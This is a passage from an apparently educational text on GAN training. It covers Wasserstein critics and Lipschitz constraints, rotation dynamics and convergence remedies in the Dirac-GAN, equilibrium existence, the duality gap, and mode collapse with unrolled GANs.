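In the standard example, the real data are points $(0, Z)$ in the plane, with $Z$ uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical segment. The generator has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces $(\theta, Z)$, the same segment shifted sideways. The shortest way to move the generated points onto the real ones is straight across, so the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta \neq 0$ and drops to 0 only at $\theta = 0$. It is the same at $\theta = 0.001$ as at $\theta = 1000$, and its gradient is zero at both, so gradient descent on it cannot improve the generator. The slope of $|\theta|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution, so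 gradient descent on the Wasserstein distance always moves the generator in the right direction.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters whenever the generator's output does, and that for ordinary neural networks it has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither result holds in general for the Jensen–Shannon or KL divergences.

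Nobody can search through all transport plans between two distributions of images, so the Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, uses an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{\lVert f \rVert_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The function $f$ gives each image a score, and the condition under the $\sup$ requires it to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two images may differ by no more than the distance between the images. Such a function can't overestimate the distance between the two distributions, because under any transport plan, the difference between the average scores is the average of $f(x) - f(y)$ over the pairs, which is at most the average of $\lVert x - y \rVert$. By the theorem, the best $f$ gives a difference exactly equal to the smallest average of $\lVert x - y \rVert$ over all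 plans. In the example with the lines, if $\theta$ is positive, $f(x_1, x_2) = -x_1$ gives real points an average score of 0 and generated ones $-\theta$, a difference of $\theta$.

In a WGAN, a neural network called the critic serves as $f$. It resembles a discriminator without the final logistic function, so its scores are unbounded. Without the Lipschitz limit, the critic could double its objective by doubling all its scores, so the objective would have no maximum. The limit also prevents the critic's output from flattening into a step between the two surfaces. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommended training the critic to its optimum, the opposite of the advice for ordinary GANs, and updated it five times for each generator update.

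*Wasserstein GAN* reports tests of the method on 64-by-64 photographs of bedrooms. With a standard DCGAN generator, both the WGAN and the ordinary GAN made good images. With a generator that had narrow layers and no batch normalization (which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch), the ordinary GAN failed to learn, but the WGAN still produced bedrooms. The critic's loss also fell as the images improved, whereas the ordinary GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed near $\log 2$ or even rose. The critic's loss was therefore useful for tracking progress, which researchers had been judging by looking at samples.

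### Limiting the critic

The dual formula requires a 1-Lipschitz critic but doesn't include a way to keep a neural network 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped the critic's weights. After each update, they reset any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of that range. Clipping makes the critic $K$-Lipschitz for some $K$ that depends on its architecture, so its loss estimates $K$ times the distance, and the losses of different critics aren't comparable. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" and invited others to improve on it. The weights take a long time to reach their limits if the range is wide, and the gradient can vanish on its way through many layers if the range is narrow.

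Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) confirmed the problem with gradients in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. They tried clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in a 12-layer critic, and each time the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed most weights to the two ends of the permitted range, which left very simple critics. On small artificial data sets, clipped critics captured only the rough outline of the data.

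Their alternative, WGAN-GP, leaves the weights alone and adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\left[\left(\lVert \nabla f(\hat x) \rVert - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = 10$$

Each $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1, rather than just preventing it from exceeding 1, because an optimal critic has a slope of 1 along the lines that join each real image to the generated image it is matched with in the optimal transport plan.

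Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random variations on the DCGAN architecture, with different depths, widths and activation functions, and trained each as a WGAN-GP and as a standard GAN on small photographs. They counted a run as a success if it passed a threshold on the Inception score, an older measure than FID where higher is better. At a threshold of 5, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, WGAN-GP alone on 147, and the standard GAN alone on none. They warned that they had designed the set to show where WGAN-GP works well. On architectures that suited both methods, the images were of similar quality.

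The penalty has several weaknesses. The argument for a slope of 1 applies when real and generated images are optimally paired, but the algorithm pairs them at random. The algorithm also checks the slope only on lines between the current real and generated images, so the region it controls shifts as the generator changes. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that high learning rates could destabilise WGAN-GP, and noted that computing the penalty takes an extra forward and backward pass through the critic. The target of 1 is also wrong at the equilibrium, because once the generator matches the data, every critic estimates a distance of zero, but the penalty still favours a critic with a slope, which pushes the generator away from the data again. Penalties with a target slope of zero avoid this.

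Miyato and colleagues controlled the slope through the weights instead. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, whose largest singular value, $\sigma(W)$, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Dividing $W$ by $\sigma(W)$ makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. The common activation functions don't increase distances, so a stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz for all inputs, not just those near the current samples. Calculating singular values exactly at every update would be slow, but a single step of an iterative approximation is accurate enough and adds little computation.

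This method, spectral normalization, guarantees only an upper bound on the network's slope, and the real slope may be much lower. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 1, but together they shrink both coordinates to a tenth. A critic limited to a slope of a tenth would underestimate the Wasserstein distance tenfold. For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues calculated $\sigma$ from a rearranged matrix of weights, which gives the true value only up to a constant factor.

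*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* used spectral normalization with the ordinary discriminator loss and the non-saturating generator loss, and did not aim for an accurate distance. It argued that any GAN might benefit from a limit on steepness, because the optimal discriminator's logit, $\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_g(x)$, can be arbitrarily steep. On three collections of photographs, the images were as good as those from earlier stabilisation methods, or better.

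### Does a Wasserstein GAN measure the Wasserstein distance?

If limiting the slope also helps GANs that don't use the Wasserstein distance, the distance may not be why WGAN succeeded. Software can compute the exact distance for small sets of images, so researchers could check the critics' estimates against it.

*How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) compared two sets of 512 photographs whose true Wasserstein distance was 24.78. After 500 updates on batches of 64, a critic with clipped weights estimated the distance as 2.34, and one with a gradient penalty estimated it as 3.59. A third method, the c-transform, estimated it as 24.16. This method trains a network to score only the real images, then calculates the highest score each generated image can have within the limits of the dual formula, so it needs no separate Lipschitz constraint.

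Training the critic for far more than five hundred updates doesn't close the gap. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) gave a WGAN-GP critic 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 photographs. The true distance was 41.21, and the critic's estimates, after correction for its actual steepness, were about a tenth of that. The critic's task is even harder in real training, because the generator usually changes after ten critic updates or fewer. Even for points in a plane, the true distance at the end of training was about seven times the estimate.

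More surprisingly, better estimates led to worse images. When Mallasto and colleagues trained generators on photographs of faces, the c-transform closely tracked the distance between batches, but the faces it produced were blurry and looked like averages of several people. The gradient penalty estimated the distance badly but produced the best faces. Stanczuk and colleagues got the same result with a stronger architecture. They also found that the WGAN-GP loss did not fall as the generated faces improved, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues, who clipped the weights and trained on images of bedrooms, had seen the loss fall as the images improved.

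The blur arises at least partly because the exact distance between two small batches depends on how well their images match in pairs, pixel by pixel. Two random batches of real faces match poorly because they show different people, whereas an average face is moderately close to every face. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch of copies of the average face was closer to real batches than other real batches were. A perfect generator would therefore get a worse loss than one that always produced the same blurry face.

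Small batches cause this, since the distance between the full distributions is zero for a perfect generator. But large enough batches are impractical. Stanczuk and colleagues calculated that even for a simple bell curve in 20 dimensions, roughly the estimated dimension of common image collections, getting the error down to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. They suspect that the distance would be a poor loss even without this problem, because it compares pixels, and the same face in different light has very different pixels. As evidence, they trained generators with a smoothed distance that needs far fewer samples, and the images were still blurry. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, since heavy smoothing turns the distance into a different quantity.

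Experiments that separate the penalty from the distance mostly suggest that regularization, meaning restrictions that keep a network's function simple or smooth, matters more than the distance. Fedus and colleagues added the WGAN-GP penalty to a non-saturating GAN, which made it less sensitive to its settings and better able to cope with many discriminator updates. On real images it performed about as well as WGAN-GP while using one discriminator update per generator update instead of five. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a discriminator built to be 1-Lipschitz improved both a WGAN and an ordinary GAN on a small artificial task. They also cite a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues, who tried 100 random configurations for each of several GAN losses and found that none was consistently best. The tests by Gulrajani and colleagues on 200 architectures can't separate the two effects, because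 WGAN-GP differed from the standard GAN in both its loss and its penalty.

Some evidence supports the other side. In Fedus and colleagues' artificial tasks, both versions of WGAN were robust to changes in settings, while the non-saturating GAN without a penalty was the most sensitive model. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of the c-transform with two objectives that kept the critic within the Lipschitz limit and estimated the distance accurately. Its images were competitive on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, so an accurate critic doesn't have to ruin the images, at least small ones. But competitive images don't show that accuracy helps, and the regularization account explains more of the results.

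Later GANs largely followed that account. StyleGAN and the newer, simpler R3GAN both use gradient penalties without the Wasserstein loss. Neither requires the discriminator to measure a distance accurately or to reach its optimum before each generator update.

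## Why the two networks can circle instead of settling

GAN training can fail even when the discriminator supplies an exact gradient that neither vanishes nor explodes. The two networks may circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Larger batches reduce noise in the gradients, but they don't stop the circling, because it comes from how the networks respond to each other.

When a network is trained on a single loss, each sufficiently small step of gradient descent lowers that loss, so the parameters can't return to an earlier position, where the loss was higher. In a GAN, each network lowers its own loss, but the other network's next step can raise it again, so the two can circle. Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each gradually adjusts to the other's habits. If the player who wins when the coins match favours heads, the opponent drifts towards tails. The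 matching player then drifts towards tails, and the opponent goes back to heads. Each keeps improving against the other's current habits, but they never settle on an even mix of heads and tails.

### A GAN with two parameters

The simplest GAN that circles instead of settling is the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder and colleagues introduced in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number, $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any number $x$ the logit $\psi x$, so each network has a single parameter. At the equilibrium both parameters are zero, so the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every number a probability of one half of being real.

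The logit of the real data is always 0, so the value function is

$$V(\theta,\psi) = \log\tfrac12 + \log(1-\sigma(\psi\theta)).$$

The generator moves down the slope of $V$ and the discriminator moves up it. With infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} = \sigma(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \psi} = -\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta.$$

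(In the paper a high score means "fake", so $\psi$ has the opposite sign there.) Suppose training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The discriminator learns that positive numbers are fake, so $\psi$ becomes negative and pushes $\theta$ down towards the data. But $\psi$ keeps falling as long as $\theta$ is positive, so the discriminator is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. $\psi$ starts to rise only once $\theta$ is negative. By the time $\psi$ is back at 0, the generator is at −1, as far from the data as it was at the start.

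In the two equations, the velocity is proportional to $(\psi, -\theta)$, which is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point $(\theta, \psi)$. The distance from the equilibrium, $\sqrt{\theta^2+\psi^2}$, therefore stays constant, and the parameters circle the equilibrium forever.

Near the equilibrium, $\sigma(\psi\theta)$ is close to one half, and the equations become linear:

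$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are $\pm i/2$. An eigenvalue's real part is the rate at which the distance from the equilibrium grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative), and its imaginary part is the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so the networks only rotate around the equilibrium. For a single loss, the corresponding matrix consists of the loss's second derivatives, so it is symmetric. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, which rules out rotation.

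Actual training takes steps of finite size, and a straight step tangent to a circle ends outside it. If both networks update simultaneously with step size $h$, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$, by Pythagoras' theorem. With $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by about 0.125% per step, or about 17% per turn of roughly 126 steps. Over 1,000 steps it grows about 3.5-fold, as long as the linear approximation holds. Smaller steps slow the growth, but Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance increases for every step size and every starting point other than the equilibrium.

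Algorithm 1 of the original GAN paper updates the networks in turn, which works slightly better than updating them simultaneously. Unless the step size is very large, the eigenvalues of a full round of updates then have absolute value exactly 1, so to a first approximation the orbit neither grows nor shrinks. In simulations the parameters kept cycling and showed no sign of converging. Extra discriminator updates in each round don't change this. The non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues at the equilibrium. Training with that loss does converge if the steps are infinitely small, but the distance from the equilibrium falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as long.

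### Do real GANs rotate?

The Dirac-GAN fails because nothing makes the discriminator flat once the generator matches the data. At $\theta = 0$ the discriminator's gradient is zero whatever the slope $\psi$ is, so any leftover slope remains and pushes the generator away from the data. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs have the same problem. If real images lie on a thin surface, a slope at right angles to the surface doesn't affect the discriminator's score for any image on it. The discriminator's loss therefore doesn't penalize the slope, but the slope still moves generated images off the surface.

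Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges when it starts near the equilibrium, provided that the real and generated distributions both fill the space around them rather than lying on thin surfaces. The Dirac-GAN shows that training can fail to converge without this condition. Distributions that fill the space but stay very close to a thin surface are hardly easier to train on, because the eigenvalues of the training dynamics lie so near the imaginary axis that only tiny learning rates work.

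The Dirac-GAN has only two parameters, far fewer than the millions in a practical GAN, so Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in GANs trained on points from two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on small photographs. They drew a straight line through parameter space from the untrained networks to the best trained ones, and measured the angle between this line and the combined gradient of both networks. Without rotation, the gradient would point along the line and reverse direction at the end. With rotation alone, it would be at right angles to the line until very close to the end. They found a mixture of both patterns with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP. The eigenvalues near the end of training also had large imaginary parts. For the non-saturating loss, they were more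 concentrated near the imaginary axis, as in the Dirac-GAN.

### Damping the rotation

A penalty on the discriminator's slope supplies the missing pull towards flatness. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\psi$, so subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective adds the term $-\gamma\psi$ to its velocity. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

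For any positive $\gamma$ both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the parameters converge. With $\gamma = 0.2$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$, and the parameters spiral inwards. At a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates shrink the orbit by about 0.9% a step on average, or nearly 7,000-fold in 1,000 steps. At $\gamma = 1$ the square root is zero and the rotation disappears. Larger values slow training again, because the penalty keeps the discriminator too flat to move the generator quickly. At $\gamma = 5$ one eigenvalue is only about −0.05.

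For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of this penalty. With $a(x)$ for the discriminator's logit,

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\lVert \nabla_x a(x) \rVert^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\lVert \nabla_x a(x) \rVert^2\right].$$

R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope at real images, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is the same everywhere, so both penalties reduce to $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. Both push the slope toward zero, whereas WGAN-GP pushes it toward 1, which prevents the Dirac-GAN from converging. Adding noise to the data and the samples, as Arjovsky and Bottou suggested, also makes the Dirac-GAN converge.

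Mescheder and colleagues tested the R1 penalty on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Without a penalty, the generators soon produced very little variety, while R1 kept training stable. On simple two-dimensional data, R1 did only slightly better than training without a penalty.

They also proved that simultaneous and alternating gradient descent with R1 or R2 converge locally, meaning that if the networks start close enough to an equilibrium and take small enough steps, they reach one, and their distance from it falls exponentially. The theorem doesn't establish how close they must start, and networks with random initial parameters may be much too far away. It also assumes that the generator can match the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any departure from the data, and that the gradients are averages over the whole distribution,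 not over a batch.

Convergence on a finite training set also does not guarantee that the generator has learned the distribution behind it. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that generated samples almost never coincide with training examples, even if the generator's distribution is exactly right. A large enough discriminator can therefore separate the two sets perfectly by memorising them. R1 and R2 penalise the discriminator's slope only at the samples, so it can be flat at each sample and steep in between. If its outputs for a real and a generated image always differ by at least $\varepsilon$, the slope somewhere between them is at least $\varepsilon$ divided by their distance, so the slope grows without limit as the images approach each other. Thanh-Tung and colleagues instead penalise any nonzero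 slope along the paths between real and generated samples.

### Different learning rates

Networks that learn at different speeds might also avoid circling. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates. In their proof, the generator's rate shrinks toward zero relative to the discriminator's. The generator then changes so slowly that the discriminator stays close to its best response, and the pair converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can lower its loss by slightly changing its own parameters.

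The proof assumes that the discriminator has a stable optimum for each generator, and that this optimum moves smoothly as the generator changes. This assumption fails for the Dirac-GAN, because whenever $\theta$ is not zero, the discriminator can do better with a steeper slope, so it has no optimum. With learning rates $a$ and $b$, the eigenvalues near the equilibrium are $\pm i\sqrt{ab}/2$. These are purely imaginary, so unequal rates stretch the circles into ellipses but do not stop the rotation. Mescheder and colleagues found in simulations that unequal rates did not help.

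Separate learning rates gave better results on images. With the DCGAN architecture, the best FID fell from 21.4 to 12.5 on faces and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With WGAN-GP, it fell from 20.5 to 9.5 on bedrooms. But in every DCGAN experiment the *generator* had the higher rate, by a factor of 5 to 50, the reverse of the arrangement in the proof. Heusel and colleagues reply that learning rates don't translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other. That may be true, but it makes the DCGAN results weak evidence for the theorem. The improvement could simply come from tuning two learning rates instead of one.

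Keeping the discriminator near its optimum can also make its gradients explode. In a small experiment by Thanh-Tung and colleagues, the gradients exploded only occasionally with equal learning rates, but with two time scales the explosion persisted throughout training.

### Looking one step ahead

Optimisation researchers knew about rotation in games long before GANs, and in 1976 Korpelevich published a remedy, the extragradient method. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied it to GANs. Each update has three parts:

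1. Compute both networks' gradients and take a trial step.
2. Compute the gradients again at the trial point.
3. Go back to the starting point and take the real step with the gradients from the trial point.

An extragradient update takes a trial step, then goes back to the starting point and steps using the gradient from the trial point. On a circular orbit, that gradient is slightly rotated from the one at the starting point, so the step leads inwards. Gidel and colleagues worked this out for the game in which one player picks $\theta$ to minimise the product $\theta\phi$ and the other picks $\phi$ to maximise it. With step size $\eta$, ordinary simultaneous updates multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, and extragradient updates multiply it by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$.

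The method needs two gradient computations per update. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, used a cheaper rule that needs only one. If $g_t$ is a network's gradient at step $t$ and $w_t$ its parameters, the rule for a network that minimises its loss is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})\right].$$

The term in round brackets is the latest change in the gradient. Adding it amounts to predicting that the gradient will change by the same amount again, which is reasonable if the other network is learning steadily. This is called the "optimistic" update. Gidel and colleagues derived the same rule by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point in the extragradient method.

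For the Dirac-GAN near its equilibrium, with a step size of 0.1, the rules compare as follows:

| Training rule | Change in distance from the equilibrium per step |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | +0.125% |
| Alternating updates | no lasting change |
| Extragradient updates | −0.125% |
| Optimistic updates | −0.125% |
| Simultaneous updates with a zero-centred penalty, $\gamma = 0.2$ | −0.9% |

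Daskalakis and colleagues proved that optimistic updates converge in bilinear games, whose value is linear in each player's parameters when the other's are fixed. Earlier guarantees covered only the average of the parameters over training. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that the convergence is exponentially fast. In one example, Daskalakis and colleagues trained a generator to learn the mean of a bell curve centred at (3, 4), against a critic that computed a linear score. Ordinary updates cycled around the mean. Momentum, WGAN-GP's penalty and extra critic updates narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it, while optimistic updates reached the mean.

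Averaging the parameters over training can also help, since the average of the points on a circle is its centre. Gidel and colleagues showed that averaging works in the product game with alternating updates. With simultaneous updates, the orbit grows so fast that the average diverges too. For deep networks, the average of many parameter settings isn't necessarily a good network, so Daskalakis and colleagues looked for an update rule whose final parameters converge.

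Theorists have extended these results beyond bilinear games, though probably not as far as real GANs. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves convergence for a wider class of "coherent" problems, in which the game and a related set of inequalities have the same solutions. In *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Franci and Grammatico (2020) prove convergence for another method that needs little computation, provided the game is monotone, which roughly means that the combined gradient never pushes the players away from a solution. They concede that GANs rarely satisfy this condition. In practice the gains have been modest. Gidel and colleagues improved both FID and the Inception score on CIFAR-10 by 4–6% over the published results for spectral normalization.

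### Is there an equilibrium to reach?

All these methods assume that an equilibrium exists. One does if the generator can match the data exactly, because that generator and a discriminator with constant output form an equilibrium. But Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, note that real generators usually can't match their training data, partly because of the restrictions that keep them stable. A generator that could reproduce a finite training set exactly would have memorised it, which is not the aim.

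Some GANs with limited generators provably have no Nash equilibrium. In one case, the data follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation above 1, and the generator can produce a bell curve with any centre but a standard deviation of at most 1. The generator is closest to the data in Wasserstein distance when its curve is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The real data are still more spread out than the generated data, so the optimal critic, $f(x) = |x|$, gives higher scores to numbers further from zero. Against this critic, the generator can raise its average score without limit by moving its centre away from zero, even though this takes it further from the data. Once it moves, the critic's best response changes too, so no pair of strategies is stable.

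Limited generators don't always have this problem. If the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the optimal critic is $-|x|$, which gives higher scores to numbers closer to zero and so keeps the generator where it is.

To test real networks, Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. In all six cases the generator's loss dropped quickly, and the images lost all their quality. Training had not ended at a Nash equilibrium, because the generator could not have lowered its loss any further there. Those GANs may still have had a Nash equilibrium, since a generator can also exploit a discriminator that is only slightly wrong.

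Berard and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the curvature of the losses. At a local Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss curves upwards in every direction. In their trained GANs it curved downwards in some directions, so the generator was at a saddle point. Most of these GANs were nevertheless stable and produced good images. Berard and colleagues had trained the two networks with separate learning rates, as Heusel and colleagues recommend, so that didn't lead to a local Nash equilibrium either.

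Berard and colleagues use a ball on a rotating saddle to explain how a saddle point can be stable. On a still saddle, the ball rolls off the low side. If the saddle turns fast enough, the low side becomes a high side before the ball gets far, and the ball stays near the centre. In a GAN, the discriminator's updates turn the saddle. A step that lowers the generator's loss against the current discriminator soon raises it against the updated one. Freezing the discriminator stops the turning, which is why it ruins the images.

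A Nash equilibrium may therefore be the wrong target. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a "proximal equilibrium", in which the discriminator may adjust to each change in the generator but incurs a penalty for moving far. A very large penalty prevents the discriminator from responding, which reduces the definition to a Nash equilibrium, while a penalty close to zero lets it give its best response to every change. They prove that the best available generator in a Wasserstein GAN forms a proximal equilibrium, even where no Nash equilibrium exists.

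### Measuring progress with the duality gap

Even when training succeeds, the generator may not get closer to the data at every step. In the Dirac-GAN with a penalty of $\gamma = 0.2$, the parameters spiral inwards, and on every turn the generator passes through the real data point twice and moves away again. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not measure this progress, because it equals $\log 2$ whenever $\theta$ is nonzero. This is consistent with the view of Fedus and colleagues that the divergence describes the equilibrium but not how training reaches it.

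Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, propose to track the duality gap instead. It compares the results of two searches, one for the discriminator that does best against the current generator and one for the generator that does best against the current discriminator:

$$\text{gap}(G,D) = \max_{D'} V(D',G) - \min_{G'} V(D,G')$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example with images A and B, the data contain both equally often but the generator produces A with probability 0.9. The optimal discriminator for this generator gives $V = -1.183$, the highest value any discriminator can reach. Against this discriminator, a generator that produced only B would lower $V$ to −2.398, so the gap is about 1.215.

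If the generator switched to an even mixture while the discriminator stayed the same, the generator would be perfect, but the gap would still be about 1.01 because it measures both networks. To judge the generator alone, Grnarova and colleagues use only the first term, which equals $C(G)$ for an ideal discriminator. They also prove that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a small gap guarantees that the generator's distribution is close to that of the data.

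Grnarova and colleagues estimate the gap for real networks by copying each network and training the copy for a fixed number of steps against the other network, which is frozen. Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test is the half of this procedure that trains the generator. Grnarova and colleagues use separate data to train the GAN, find the strongest opponents and calculate the gap, so that memorised examples don't distort the result. The search for opponents is approximate, and a weak search underestimates the gap.

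In tests on simple two-dimensional data, the gap fell to zero when training succeeded and stayed large or oscillated when training failed. For a GAN that had come to produce only a single digit, the gap was flat but above zero, so a steady curve alone doesn't show that training has worked. On photographs, the gap correlated closely with FID. Because it doesn't depend on an image classifier, Grnarova and colleagues could also use it for text, sound and cosmological data.

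If a GAN has no Nash equilibrium, its duality gap can never be zero, however good the generator becomes. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) therefore bases the measure on the proximal equilibrium, so that it accounts for the discriminator's ability to respond.

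## Mode collapse: when the generator produces too little variety

A GAN can produce images that are convincing but too alike to reflect the distribution it was meant to learn, a failure called mode collapse. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, but in this context the word usually means a distinct kind of data, such as the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits.

The term "mode collapse" covers three failures. A generator may omit whole kinds of data. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, give the example of a model that learns from pictures of animals, including lizards, but never produces a lizard. A generator may also repeat itself within a kind, turning very different noise vectors into almost the same lizard. Finally, it may rotate, producing only lizards for a while and then only birds. Lin and colleagues point out that omission and repetition can each occur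 without the other, though most papers don't distinguish them. Rotation is visible only over time, because a generator saved at any one moment omits most of the data.

In the original GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator could cause a form of collapse they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps so many noise vectors to the same image that its output lacks the variety of the data.

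### Why the outputs converge

Suppose the discriminator is fixed. It scores each image separately, so variety doesn't help the generator, which lowers the value function most by producing only the highest-scoring image. In the earlier example with images A and B, the generator's best response was to produce only B, although half of the real images were A.

GAN training is supposed to solve $\min_G \max_D V$, where the discriminator gives its best response to each generator. Swapping the two operations gives $\max_D \min_G V$, where the generator responds to a fixed discriminator. In the idealised game both problems have the same value, $-\log 4$, but different solutions. The best discriminator in the swapped problem outputs one half for every image, so every generator does equally well against it, including one that always produces the same picture. Only the original problem requires the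 generator to match the data, and updating the two networks in turn by gradient descent doesn't enforce either order.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each step of the generator as a partial collapse towards the point that the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then learns to give that point a low score, the generator moves to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely, much as in matching pennies.

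A collapsed generator also has trouble producing varied images again. As Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explain in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, the discriminator soon recognises the repeated image as fake, but identical images receive identical gradients. All the copies therefore move in the same direction and never separate.

### Unrolling the discriminator

Metz and colleagues demonstrated rotation on points in a plane. Their data formed eight clusters, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, whose centres were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. Neighbouring clusters were about 1.5 apart, with almost no data between them. An ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster throughout training and never gave substantial probability to more than one at a time.

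Their remedy, unrolling, trains the generator against the discriminator's future response:

1. Starting from the current discriminator, simulate $K$ of its updates against the current generator.
2. Calculate the generator's loss against the simulated discriminator, and update the generator with the gradient of this loss, including the effect of the generator's parameters on the simulated updates.
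3. Discard the simulated discriminator and give the real one a single ordinary update.

If $\theta_G$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\theta_D^K$ for those of the simulated discriminator, the generator's gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

Giving the real discriminator $K$ extra updates would supply only the first term. The second term accounts for the discriminator's response, because changing the generator also changes the simulated updates. If the generator moves towards a single point, the simulated discriminator lowers that point's score, so the generator gains less from the move. The second term is zero when $K$ is zero. It also disappears when the simulated discriminator reaches its optimum, because its parameters then no longer affect $V$ to first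 order.

Near the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, one simulated step of size $\eta$ changes the generator's velocity from $\psi/2$ to $\psi/2 - \eta\theta/2$. The added part pulls the generator towards the data, and half of it comes from the second term of the gradient. With this change and a step size of 0.1 throughout, simultaneous updates shrink the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.125% per step on average, the same rate as the extragradient method.

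With ten simulated steps, the generator soon spread over all eight clusters and stayed there. Under the usual schedule, three simulated steps were enough with or without the second term, probably because they brought this small discriminator close to its optimum. The term did help when the discriminator lagged behind. With five generator updates for each discriminator update, training needed five simulated steps with the term and ten without it.

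Metz and colleagues also tried training the generator against several past discriminators at once. This didn't visibly help, and the result was less stable the further apart in training those discriminators were. They suggest that an old discriminator is accurate only in the regions where it was trained, so the generator can exploit its errors elsewhere.

Rotation does not always happen on such data. Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with larger networks on a similar ring of eight clusters, and it covered 6.3 clusters on average. Unrolling also takes a lot of computation, because the amount needed for each generator update grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps.

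### Counting modes with Stacked MNIST

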